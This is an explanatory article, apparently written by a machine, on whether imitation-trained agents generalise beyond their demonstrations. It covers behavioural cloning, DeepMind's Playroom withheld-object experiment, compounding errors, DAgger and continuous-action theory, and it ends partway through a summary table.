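# Whether imitation-trained agents generalise beyond their training data

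## What would count as going beyond the training data?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from recordings of someone who can already do it. Each recording, called a demonstration, stores what an expert, usually a person, observed and did during one episode. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, robot arms, game-playing programs and language models. Its appeal is largely practical, because people can record themselves tidying a kitchen many times instead of writing rules for tidying it or a formula that scores how tidy it is.

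Suppose a person steers a one-armed household robot with a camera by remote control through a few hundred episodes in a single kitchen, each beginning with an instruction such as "put the red mug on the shelf". The recordings include red mugs and blue bowls but no blue mug. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a policy, a rule that maps the robot's observations and the instruction to its next action. Whether that policy can handle a blue mug, a teapot or a different kitchen is a question about generalisation, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

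### Behavioural cloning

The most direct way to get from demonstrations to a policy is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning: the expert's observation is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. The policy, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, assigns a probability to every action it could take next. Training adjusts θ to maximise

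$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action the expert took at moment $t$ and $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to then, the instruction included. Suppose that at one recorded moment the gripper surrounds the mug's handle and the person closes it. A policy that gives "close" a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 for that moment, one that gives it 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 scores −4.6. Summed over millions of moments, the score rewards a policy for putting its probability where the expert's actions were. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) gives the equivalent statement that training minimises the divergence between the expert's distribution over actions and the policy's.

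The objective averages only over the expert's observations, so it sets no target for any others. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, calls the desired response to an unseen observation "nominally undefined" and says the policy must infer it by generalising. What the robot does with a blue mug therefore depends on how the network generalises, which depends on its architecture, any earlier training, and how varied the demonstrations were.

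### Why "not literally in the data" is too weak

Almost every success by an agent happens in a situation that its training data do not contain, so success in a new situation is too weak a standard for going beyond the data. The DeepMind agents acted in a simulated playroom and received images of 96 by 72 pixels, which with three colour values per pixel makes 20,736 numbers per frame. Moving a mug by a centimetre or tilting the camera slightly changes thousands of those numbers. The instructions also varied, with 320,144 different ones in the group's 610,608 recorded episodes.

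Some benchmarks use new scenes even when they measure in-distribution performance, meaning performance on the same range of situations as the training data. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives every demonstration and every test its own scene with its own set of distracting objects. Every trial in the in-distribution part of the benchmark is therefore absent from the training data, but most of these trials are not out-of-distribution in any interesting sense.

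A more ambitious standard uses the geometric distinction between interpolation, which means filling in between known points, and extrapolation, which means going past them. The boundary is usually defined as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. If the demonstrations had the mug at 20 cm and 80 cm along the counter, then 50 cm is inside the hull and 90 cm is outside. If each training point has two measurements instead of one, the hull is generally a polygon. With three it is a solid, and the same definition applies in higher dimensions.

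Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition to high-dimensional data in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless $N$ exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The playroom training set has under a billion frames (some 550,000 episodes averaging about 1,660 steps), and each frame has far more than 100 numbers. Camera frames are not uniform draws from a ball, so the threshold is only a guide to scale. But they found the same pattern in real images and in the internal representations of a trained image network. When they kept 10 of that network's 512 dimensions, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.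 With 30 dimensions, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for two sets of photographs.

Image classifiers do well on test sets that lie outside the convex hull of their training data, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a case hard. If extrapolation means leaving the hull, then the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong both count as extrapolation.

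Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to four or eight numbers, with hardly any loss of accuracy, and found that most test images then lay inside the hull. Both results can hold. In the kitchen example, a mug at 50 cm is halfway between mugs at 20 cm and 80 cm, but its photograph is not the average of their photographs, which would show two faint mugs. The same situation is therefore inside the hull when described by position and outside it when described by pixels. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside or outside the hull did. His networks classified digits and small photographs and were not policies, but the choice of coordinates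 matters for policies too.

It is more promising to describe situations by a few meaningful factors, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does, but the hull still gives odd results. In one of the survey's examples, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The survey classes a test with both at 0.5 as "combinatorial interpolation", because the agent has met each value separately, but strictly the hull of that training set is a triangle and the test point lies outside it. "Between" also has no meaning for unordered factors such as colour or type of object. And some factors may not vary at all in the data. If every demonstration used the same shelf, a higher shelf lies in a direction in which the training data never vary. *Interpolation,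 Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this case hyperpolation and distinguishes it from extrapolation.

### A ladder of novelty

It is more useful to ask which factor changed, and whether the demonstrations gave the agent any basis for coping with the change.

| What is new | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Arrangement | The red mug stands at a spot on the counter where no demonstration had it |
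| Instance of a known kind | A taller red mug with a square handle |
| Combination of known parts | A blue mug, after red mugs and blue bowls |
| Kind of object | A teapot, after only mugs and bowls |
| Environment | The red mug, in another family's kitchen |
| Task | Wiping the shelf, after only putting things on it |
| Harder version of a known task | Shelving five mugs in a given order, after one at a time |

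Robot benchmarks divide generalisation into levels differently. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used four: new placements, new combinations of seen objects and textures, new objects, and new tasks. GemBench, introduced in *Towards Generalizable Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (Garcia, Chen and Schmid, 2024), has finer distinctions. To test new combinations, a policy that has handled a yellow button and a rose-coloured bulb must press a rose button. To test a new instance of a familiar object, a policy trained on a unit with three drawers is given a unit with four. To test a new kind of object, a policy that has closed a laptop lid must close the lid of a grill. At the highest level, a policy that has opened drawers and picked up objects separately must open a drawer and put several items inside in a stated order.

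The order of the rungs is only approximate, although Jiang and colleagues call each of their levels strictly harder than the one before, and Kirk and colleagues likewise expect unseen combinations to be easier than values wholly outside the training range. An agent may handle an unfamiliar teapot shaped much like a mug more easily than a familiar mug lying on its side, and a new environment can mean a different tablecloth or a different house. Averaging over rungs can also hide differences between agents. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) describe two block-stacking agents with identical test accuracy, one of which copes with new colours but fails on longer sequences, while the other does the reverse. They propose counting distance from the training contexts in edits to the scene description, and reporting the greatest distance at which an agent still reaches a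 chosen success rate. This is better than a single average, but an edit count treats swapping one familiar colour for another as equal to introducing an object the agent has never seen.

### How few parts make many combinations

New combinations need separate attention because there are so many of them. If the kitchen holds 30 kinds of object in 10 colours, there are 300 possible pairs. Thirty demonstrations, one per object with each colour appearing three times, would include every object and every colour but leave 270 pairs unseen. With eight places to put things, there are 2,400 triples, but thirty demonstrations can still show every object, colour and place. In general, as *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) notes, $N$ factors with $k$ values each have $k^N$ combinations, but covering each value takes only about $kN$ changes to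 the scene. GemBench's training tasks, for example, mention 20 objects and 20 colours in only 31 variations.

An agent with compositional generalisation can handle new combinations of parts it has seen, without a demonstration of each one. Experimenters often test for this by withholding a single combination from training, as DeepMind's group did with orange ducks. The ability matters to designers of household robots because no one can demonstrate every combination.

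Models that have seen each part once often still fail on new combinations. In tests of image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. A greater variety of combinations helped, but more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for robot instructions with three parts. Covering every part once still gave poor results when the training set was small, and success on an unseen triple rose with the number of its pairs that had appeared in training. In the kitchen, 300 well-chosen demonstrations, an eighth of the 2,400 triples, can include every object with every colour, every object in every place and every colour in every place. Success on an unseen triple after those 300 goes much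 less far beyond the training data than the same success after thirty.

### Predicting the expert and doing the task

There are two ways to score a policy on any rung. The easier one is to measure how closely its actions match the expert's at each recorded moment in demonstrations held out of training. The other is a closed-loop test, in which the robot acts, its actions change what it sees next, and someone checks whether the mug ends up on the shelf. Jiang and colleagues used both, choosing among versions of their model by held-out accuracy and then measuring success in a simulator.

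Error on held-out demonstrations and success on the real robot can disagree badly. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking out a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He scored them on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations cannot show this failure because the person in them always moved. Cutting the idle seconds from the start of each training episode raised success in matched runs from 2 of 40 to 34 of 70.

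Part of the mismatch between held-out error and success arises because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of predicted action than others. But the mismatch remains in the only pair he scored over equal stretches, SmolVLA and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a pretrained image-and-text model. With 200 demonstrations, they had nearly equal held-out errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of this difference came from how often the arm started. Among the SmolVLA attempts in which it did start, held-out error predicted success well. The study covers one task on one arm, so the size of the gap may not transfer. Held-out recordings contain only situations the expert got into, while an agent's small errors can carry it into others, and these reasons for the gap should apply to other tasks and arms.

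The failure to start also has little to do with new objects or new rooms. A policy can fail a closed-loop test that requires only the lowest level of generalisation on the ladder, or even less.

### Zero-shot and adapted performance

A result also depends on what the agent received between training and test. In a zero-shot test, it gets no further training on the new task or setting. Kirk and colleagues also exclude any data from the test environments, though a policy with memory may still adjust within an episode. If the owner of the second kitchen records twenty demonstrations there and retrains the robot, later success shows how quickly it adapts rather than how well it generalises without further training.

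Good studies report a model's performance before and after further training separately. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) does this for a robot model called DreamZero, which it tested on ten tasks absent from the model's pretraining, including ironing and untying shoelaces. Before further training, DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, against 16.3% for pretrained vision-language-action models (VLAs). Models trained on a task can also serve as a baseline for one that wasn't. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a general image-and-text model received a written description of the robot's action space but no demonstrations of the task. It did about as well as VLAs trained on roughly 30 demonstrations per task.

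"Zero-shot" means that an agent was not trained for the test, but it may still have seen similar things in earlier training. On the two-armed half of MESA, π0.5 was trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and succeeded in 68.7% of trials in the in-distribution suite, but in only 18.6% in the suite with kinds of object absent from those demonstrations. GPT-6.1-Sol, a language model that controlled the same robot without any of the demonstrations, went from 41.2% to 52.4%. Its rise may be partly due to the different tasks in the two suites, because it was much better at picking and placing objects than at passing them between hands. But the objects missing from MESA's demonstrations were probably not new to a model trained on a large share of the world's text and images.

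## What did DeepMind's withheld-object experiment show?

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports DeepMind's equivalent of the blue-mug test, run on its playroom agents. The researchers removed every orange duck from an agent's training but kept ducks of other colours and other orange objects. When they told the agent to lift an orange duck, it succeeded almost as often as an agent trained with orange ducks. This is good evidence that the agent could combine a colour and an object it had only seen separately, but the researchers drew a much broader conclusion.

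### The Playroom and its recordings

The Playroom is a simulated L-shaped room whose size, furniture and contents change in every episode. The simulator chooses small objects from 23 kinds, including rubber ducks, mugs, helicopters and teddy bears, and gives each a colour from a list of ten. A player controls a virtual robot that can walk, look around, type messages and pick things up. Picking things up is easier than in real robotics because an outline appears around any object within reach and a single action grabs it.

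DeepMind collected demonstrations by paying people to play in pairs. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", explored the room and typed an instruction or question to suit the room. The other, the solver, carried out the instruction or answered the question. Some prompts included an extra request, such as to refer to objects by colour or use words like "not". Each episode lasted up to two minutes, and the 610,608 recorded episodes total about two years of play.

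The researchers count each of the setters' 320,144 different utterances as a separate task. This overstates the variety, since "lift the duck" and "please lift the duck" are the same task, and the agent's whole vocabulary was about 550 words. But the recordings are far more varied than a few hundred demonstrations in one kitchen, because the room changed every time and the setters made up their own requests.

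### How the agent learned

Human raters watched recordings of an agent trained only by behavioural cloning as it responded to replayed human instructions, and judged it successful in 20% of episodes. Adding other kinds of training raised this to 57%.

The researchers first added two auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that shape how a network represents what it sees. In one, the network judged whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. In the other, it judged whether an object matching a phrase such as "yellow duck" was in view, and the simulator supplied the correct answer. The second task matters for the duck test because it trained the network directly on pairings of colour and object, using labels that did not come from human demonstrations.

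The next addition was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a reward from the demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, receives about a second of behaviour and estimates the probability $D$ that a human produced it. The agent's reward is

$$r = -\ln(1 - D)$$

so behaviour with a 10% estimated chance of being human earns about 0.1 and behaviour with a 90% chance earns about 2.3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase this reward. It does so inside the Playroom, where one copy of the agent sets tasks for another, and it therefore practises in situations that its own actions have created. A purely cloned agent gets no such practice. In the last version, half of the practice episodes replayed the actions of a recorded human setter, because an untrained setter often gave impossible instructions.

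The researchers also wrote six scripted probe tasks, in which the simulator issues a request and checks the outcome. In the lifting probe, the agent must raise the named object above one metre without picking up anything else first. In the positioning probe, it must get one named object within a metre of another.

| Training | Success according to human raters | Lifting probe | Positioning probe |
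|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| With auxiliary objectives | 37% | 55% | 19% |
| With GAIL as well | 47% | 76% | 32% |
| With replayed setters as well | 57% | 79% | 37% |
| Human players | above 90% | 93% | 65% |

In live interactions, where a person acted as the setter, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time, and human solvers again succeeded more than 90% of the time. The setters made ordinary requests in ordinary Playroom rooms, so unfamiliar combinations did not cause most of the agent's failures. In its announcement of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind acknowledged that there were "many tasks that they [the agents] cannot cope with".

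### Action prediction ranked the agents differently

The Playroom agents also showed the mismatch between prediction and performance that Cowling later found on a real robot arm. On held-out human episodes, the two versions with GAIL were worse at predicting the human's actions than the two without it, but they were better at the tasks according to both the scripted probes and the human raters. Selecting an agent by its held-out prediction score would have meant choosing one that succeeded in at most 37% of episodes over one that succeeded in 57%.

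One reason is that the prediction score gives every moment equal weight, as DeepMind's researchers explained in a follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). Players spend most of an episode doing nothing, and a policy can score well by predicting this inactivity. A grasp may happen only once, so getting it wrong lowers the policy's average score only slightly but makes it fail the task. Their other example is a T-shaped maze, where the only decision that matters is whether to turn left or right at the junction.

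The follow-up also measured how well several scores that don't require live interaction reproduced the ranking of agents from live interactions with people. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, held-out prediction reached 0.46, the scripted probes reached 0.64, and a new method, the Standardised Test Suite, reached 0.81. The new method replays a recorded human episode up to a chosen moment, gives the agent control, and has people judge what the agent does next. This makes it a closed-loop test, although each trial starts from a situation a human reached.

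In the follow-up, held-out prediction still helped to identify very poor agents, but it was little help in telling good ones apart. Similarly, Cowling found that within each type of robot policy, lower held-out error correlated with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations did. Among policies of one type trained on the same demonstrations, held-out error did not predict which would do better.

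DeepMind used the scripted probes for all of its scaling and transfer experiments. Their correlation with human judgement was 0.64, so they are an imperfect substitute for it, particularly for comparing agents of different designs. They are more reliable for comparing two agents that differ only in their training data, as in the duck test.

### More data and more kinds of task

The first of the four experiments varied the amount of data. The researchers trained two versions of the agent, one with GAIL and one without, on datasets ranging from 34,000 to 548,000 episodes. Each doubling raised the average probe score by about the same amount, so the score after $N$ episodes was roughly

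$$S(N) \approx S(N_0) + c \log_2 \frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is the smallest dataset and $c$ is the gain per doubling. The gain was larger with GAIL, especially on tasks that required following an instruction. Equal gains per doubling become expensive, however. The first doubling took 34,000 extra episodes and the last took 274,000. The extra episodes also came from the same range of rooms and requests, so the experiment shows that more demonstrations make the agent more competent within that range. It does not test whether the agent can go beyond it.

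In the second experiment, an agent trained on all the prompts did as well as or better than agents trained on the data for a single prompt. The researchers attribute this to skills such as walking to an object, grasping it and recognising its name, which carry over between tasks. This is plausible, but the agent trained on all the prompts also had much more data. The lifting prompts, for example, account for only about 90,000 of the 610,608 episodes.

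The third experiment gives stronger evidence of transfer. The researchers separated out 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place", trained agents on different fractions of them, with or without the rest of the data, and tested the agents on the positioning probe. An agent trained on an eighth of the positional episodes, about 9,000, plus all the other data reached 60% of the performance of an agent trained on the full dataset. An agent trained on the same eighth alone reached 7%. The agent trained on the 9,000 episodes plus the other data also outperformed one trained on all 73,000 positional episodes alone, so it must have learned something useful for positioning from episodes about other tasks.

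This result concerns how quickly the agent learns from relatively few examples, since even the smallest fraction contained thousands of demonstrations of the task. The filter also matched only words, so an instruction to bring an object over, arrange some toys or make a row could stay in the other data if it avoided the three verbs, although it requires much the same skill. The 60% is also relative to a low ceiling. The full-size agent with GAIL succeeded in 32% of positioning trials. If the smaller network in this experiment had a similar ceiling, 60% of it would be about one success in five.

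### The missing ducks

For the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly picked one combination of colour and object, the orange duck. They used the simulator's records to find every episode with an orange duck in the room, whether or not anyone mentioned it, and removed all 23,000 from the training data. They also kept orange ducks out of the rooms in which the agent practised with GAIL. Otherwise, the agent could have encountered them during practice and earned rewards for handling them.

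The agent could still learn a great deal about ducks and about the colour orange. The 23,000 removed episodes were about 4% of the dataset. If other combinations were about as common, very roughly 150,000 of the remaining episodes had ducks of other colours and 300,000 had other orange objects. The phrase "orange duck" may also have remained in the data, because the filter checked for objects and not for words. For example, a setter could have asked whether there was an orange duck in a room that had none.

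The researchers then compared this agent with one trained on an equal number of unrestricted episodes. Both agents used auxiliary objectives and GAIL, and their network was somewhat smaller than that of the main agents. In the Lift probe, agents were told to lift an orange duck in a room that always contained at least one duck of another colour. If the orange duck were the only duck, an agent could succeed while ignoring the word "orange". When there is also a yellow duck, an agent that ignores colour lifts the wrong one about half the time and fails.

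An agent could also take the opposite shortcut, ignoring the word "duck" and lifting anything orange. The distractor ducks do not rule this out. Testing for it would require an orange object of another kind in the room. The Playroom is furnished at random, so it would often contain one, but the researchers describe only the ducks as deliberate distractors.

In the Colour probe, the room contained a single orange duck and the agent had to name the duck's colour. This usefully complements the Lift probe because the training data favour a wrong answer. An agent that had memorised which colours go with ducks would answer yellow, blue or some other colour it had seen on one, so it had to use what it saw to answer "orange".

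On both probes, the agent that had never encountered an orange duck did almost as well as the agent with unrestricted data. The researchers report only a small drop across all the versions of the test. Withholding the combination therefore did little extra damage, but the comparison doesn't show that either agent did well. On the ordinary colour probe, the full-size agent with GAIL gave an accepted answer only 47% of the time, compared with 73% for human players.

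### From one duck to compound concepts

The researchers wrote that they had "every reason to believe" that other compound concepts would give similar results. This is a reasonable expectation for other pairs of colour and object, because choosing the pair at random prevented them from picking an easy one, and nothing about orange ducks seems special. But a single success is weak statistical evidence, since a random choice would still succeed 10% of the time if only one pair in ten could pass.

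The test was also an easy one of its type. With 23 kinds of object and ten colours there are 230 pairs, and the agent had almost certainly seen all of them except the orange duck, including ducks in nine other colours and 22 other kinds of small orange object. The verb was familiar too, and lifting an orange duck takes the same movements as lifting a yellow one, so the only new part was identifying the right object or naming its colour. Later robot benchmarks withhold many combinations at once, some of which also change the movements required.

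Earlier work at DeepMind had found that some compound concepts are much harder than others. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents with programmed rewards instead of demonstrations. They divided both the colours and the shapes into two groups and withheld every combination of the second group of colours with the second group of shapes. In the test rooms, the wrong object matched the right one in either colour or shape, so agents could not reliably pick the right object by colour alone or shape alone. Across five separately trained agents in a 3D room, accuracy on the withheld combinations averaged 97%. This is stronger evidence than the duck test that agents can recombine colours with objects, though these agents did not learn by imitation.

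The agents had mixed success with new combinations of verbs and objects. In one experiment, they learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. When Hill and colleagues asked for the other seven to be put on the bed, the agents succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 99% on the training tasks. In a separate version with a larger set of objects, they succeeded over 90% of the time.

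Negation was harder still. The agents learned to find named objects and, for some of those objects, to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box". The test used "not" with objects that had never followed it in training. When only six objects had followed "not" in training, accuracy was 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the agents often went to the object they should have avoided. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 such training objects and to 78% with 100. The researchers suspected that, with few examples, the agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects instead of learning what "not" means before any noun.

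The 2019 experiments give a specific reason to doubt that success with a colour and an object extends to compound concepts in general. They do not show that the Playroom agents would have failed at negation, because those agents had more varied data, and greater variety helped in the 2019 experiments. The Playroom recordings included thousands of episodes in which setters were asked to use negation words, so the researchers could have tested negation by withholding "not" with particular objects.

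The duck experiment also cannot show how well behavioural cloning generalises by itself. The agent had also learned from the simulator's labels for coloured objects and from practice with GAIL, either of which could have contributed to the result. The researchers did not report the same test on an agent trained only by behavioural cloning.

### The 2021 successor

DeepMind's next agent came closer to pure cloning. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), which learned from 2.94 years of human play in the Playhouse, a larger, multi-room environment. The researchers dropped GAIL and the simulator's labels, kept behavioural cloning and the image-instruction matching task, and changed the network so that it planned eight small movements at a time.

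MIA succeeded in over 70% of its live interactions, about three quarters of the human rate. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier agent's 59% because the Playhouse was a different environment. On the same Playroom data, however, MIA outperformed the earlier agent with cloning and auxiliary objectives by 20% on average across the scripted probes. Much of the benefit of the earlier additions therefore did not require practice in the simulator or privileged labels. Held-out loss was again a poor predictor of performance with people, as agents did worse in every case when the researchers stopped training at the point of lowest loss.

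The researchers also tested MIA on a new object and a new verb, which is harder than a new pairing of familiar ones. The object was a drum, which had not appeared in the original data, and the verb was "clear", meaning to remove everything from a surface. MIA could not handle either without further training. After additional training that included less than 12 hours of human play with drums, it could lift a drum and name its colour at close to its peak performance. About one hour of demonstrations was enough for near-optimal performance at clearing surfaces. The agent could already pick up and move objects, but it had previously had no demonstrations that connected those actions with the word "clear".

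## Why do small errors carry an agent outside its demonstrations?

Suppose the kitchen robot reaches for the red mug and stops two centimetres to the left of the handle. The person who recorded the demonstrations never did this, so no recording shows how to recover from it. Without an example to follow, the policy is more likely to make a mistake in its next action than it was in the previous one. If the gripper then nudges the mug, both the arm and the mug are in positions that no demonstration contains.

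Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data, while the right answer for each input stays the same. In much of machine learning, something external causes the shift, such as a new camera. In imitation learning, the policy's own actions can cause it, even when the kitchen and mug are the same as in the demonstrations.

### The quadratic bound

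Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose an episode lasts $H$ steps (its horizon) and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate, the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. The worst case is that this step and all later ones are bad, which adds a cost of at most $H-t+1$. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives

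$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; H^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ counts the opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 10 bad steps. If the error rate is the same at every step and the agent never recovers, step $t$ is bad with probability $1 - 0.999^t$, and the expected total is about 4.9 bad steps. If the agent recovers immediately, so that each mistake spoils only the step on which it happens, the expected total is 0.1. Both agents have the same error rate on the expert's states, but the one that never recovers has about 49 times as many bad steps. Over the 1,660 steps of an average Playroom episode, the same error rate would give about 850 bad steps without recovery and 1.7 with it.

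Mistakes can actually grow quadratically, so the growth does not come only from a loose proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. The formula for its expected mistakes describes a chain in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, close to the number expected without recovery. The bound describes the worst case, but a task in which mistakes are easy to undo can have an expected total near 0.1 mistakes.

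### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

An expert can show a policy what to do in situations that the original demonstrations lack. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that does this in rounds. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations and then acts, while the algorithm records the states it reaches. For each of those states, the expert says what they would have done. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In the early rounds, the expert can choose the actions for a random share of the steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

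The corresponding guarantee is

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u H \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the gripper misses the handle and an expert would need five steps to back off and try again. Then $u$ is 5, and the earlier numbers give at most 0.5 bad steps. If the slip knocks the mug to the floor and breaks it, even an expert cannot finish the task. In that case $u$ is as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can teach a policy how to recover, but only where recovery is possible.

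The guarantee also requires a policy that can keep $\epsilon$ low on all the collected states. A network too simple to learn both the expert's normal behaviour and the corrections will have a higher error rate than it had on the demonstrations alone. The number of rounds the theory requires grows roughly in proportion to $uH$, although far fewer were enough in the experiments.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so steering errors send the kart over the edge. The policy was a linear rule that set the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve plain cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After five rounds of DAgger, with one lap collected per round, the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did.

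The results were similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of being pressed against one. The cloned policy often ended up in that position and stayed there. More demonstrations of good jumping did not help. DAgger collected examples from the stuck positions, and the policy learned to get free.

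A third test, on handwriting recognition, had a much weaker feedback loop. The model read words one letter at a time, and its input for each letter included its guess for the previous one. Ordinary training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small because most of the input was an image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

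DAgger's main drawback is that an expert has to be available to label new states after every round. DeepMind used GAIL to give its Playroom agents similar practice in states they reached themselves, but with a learned reward instead of expert labels.

### When longer tasks carry no penalty

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples. If a policy uses the same rule at every step, a hundred recordings of 1,000 steps give it ten times as many examples of that rule as a hundred recordings of 100 steps. Its error rate per step may then fall in proportion to the task length $H$, leaving the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode about the same. This removes one factor of $H$. The other disappears if the total penalty for an episode has a fixed maximum, as it does when the robot is scored only on whether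 it passes or fails.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes how training with the log-loss can achieve this when actions are discrete. The log-loss is the negative of the log-probability objective used for the kitchen robot. Reducing it brings the policy's distribution over entire episodes closer to the expert's, instead of only matching actions one at a time. The result holds only if the network can represent the expert's rule, and it suits agents that choose among a finite set of options, such as chess moves or words.

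This corrects the claim that cloning must get worse as tasks get longer. With the same number of demonstrations, mistakes that can ruin an episode need not become more common in longer episodes. Covariate shift remains, because a single mistake can still ruin an episode.

### Why continuous actions are harder

A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot arm that should move 12 millimetres may move 12.1. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with learning a smooth curve from $n$ exact points on it. A learner can reduce its typical distance from the curve to about $1/n$, yet its chance of predicting a new value exactly remains zero. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, $\epsilon$ is 1 and both the quadratic bound and the log-loss result become useless. For continuous actions, we need to know whether small errors shrink or grow as the episode goes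 on.

Small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which a policy can be very accurate on the expert's states, but its error when it acts is larger by a factor proportional to at least $1.05^H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. The value of $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades, both when nothing reacts to it and when the expert is in control.

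The proof uses two worlds with different physics but identical expert recordings. To match the recordings, the policy has to copy certain corrections. In one version of the example, copying them means that a small deviation in a direction absent from the recordings is multiplied at every step by $1.5 + a$ in the first world and by $-0.875 + a$ in the second. Here $a$ is the policy's response to that deviation, which it cannot learn from the demonstrations. If $a$ is 0, the deviation grows in the first world. If $a$ is −0.6, it shrinks in the first world (a factor of 0.9) but grows in the second (a factor of −1.475). No value of $a$ makes the deviation shrink in both worlds, because both factors would have to lie between −1 and 1, a range only 2 wide, and they are always 2.375 apart.

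Longer demonstrations do not help in these problems. The expert removes the deviation that matters in the first step or so and never shows it again, so the policy cannot learn from the later steps how to correct it. In the discrete case, by contrast, the extra steps gave the policy more evidence about a rule it needed.

The $1.05^H$ result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add either no random noise or the same random noise everywhere. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, with growth proportional to $2^H$ up to a ceiling. This result holds for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including methods with memory, as long as the system has enough dimensions for the length of the task.

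Both are worst-case theorems, so they show that such problems exist, not that most robots face them. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the penalty for plain cloning grows only in proportion to $H$ if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert's control is stable. The recordings then include small deviations in every direction that matters, along with the expert's response to them.

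These results do not contradict one another, because they make different assumptions:

| Setting | Main assumption | Effect of horizon $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Fixed chance $\epsilon$ of a wrong action on the expert's states | Extra cost of at most $H^2\epsilon$ |
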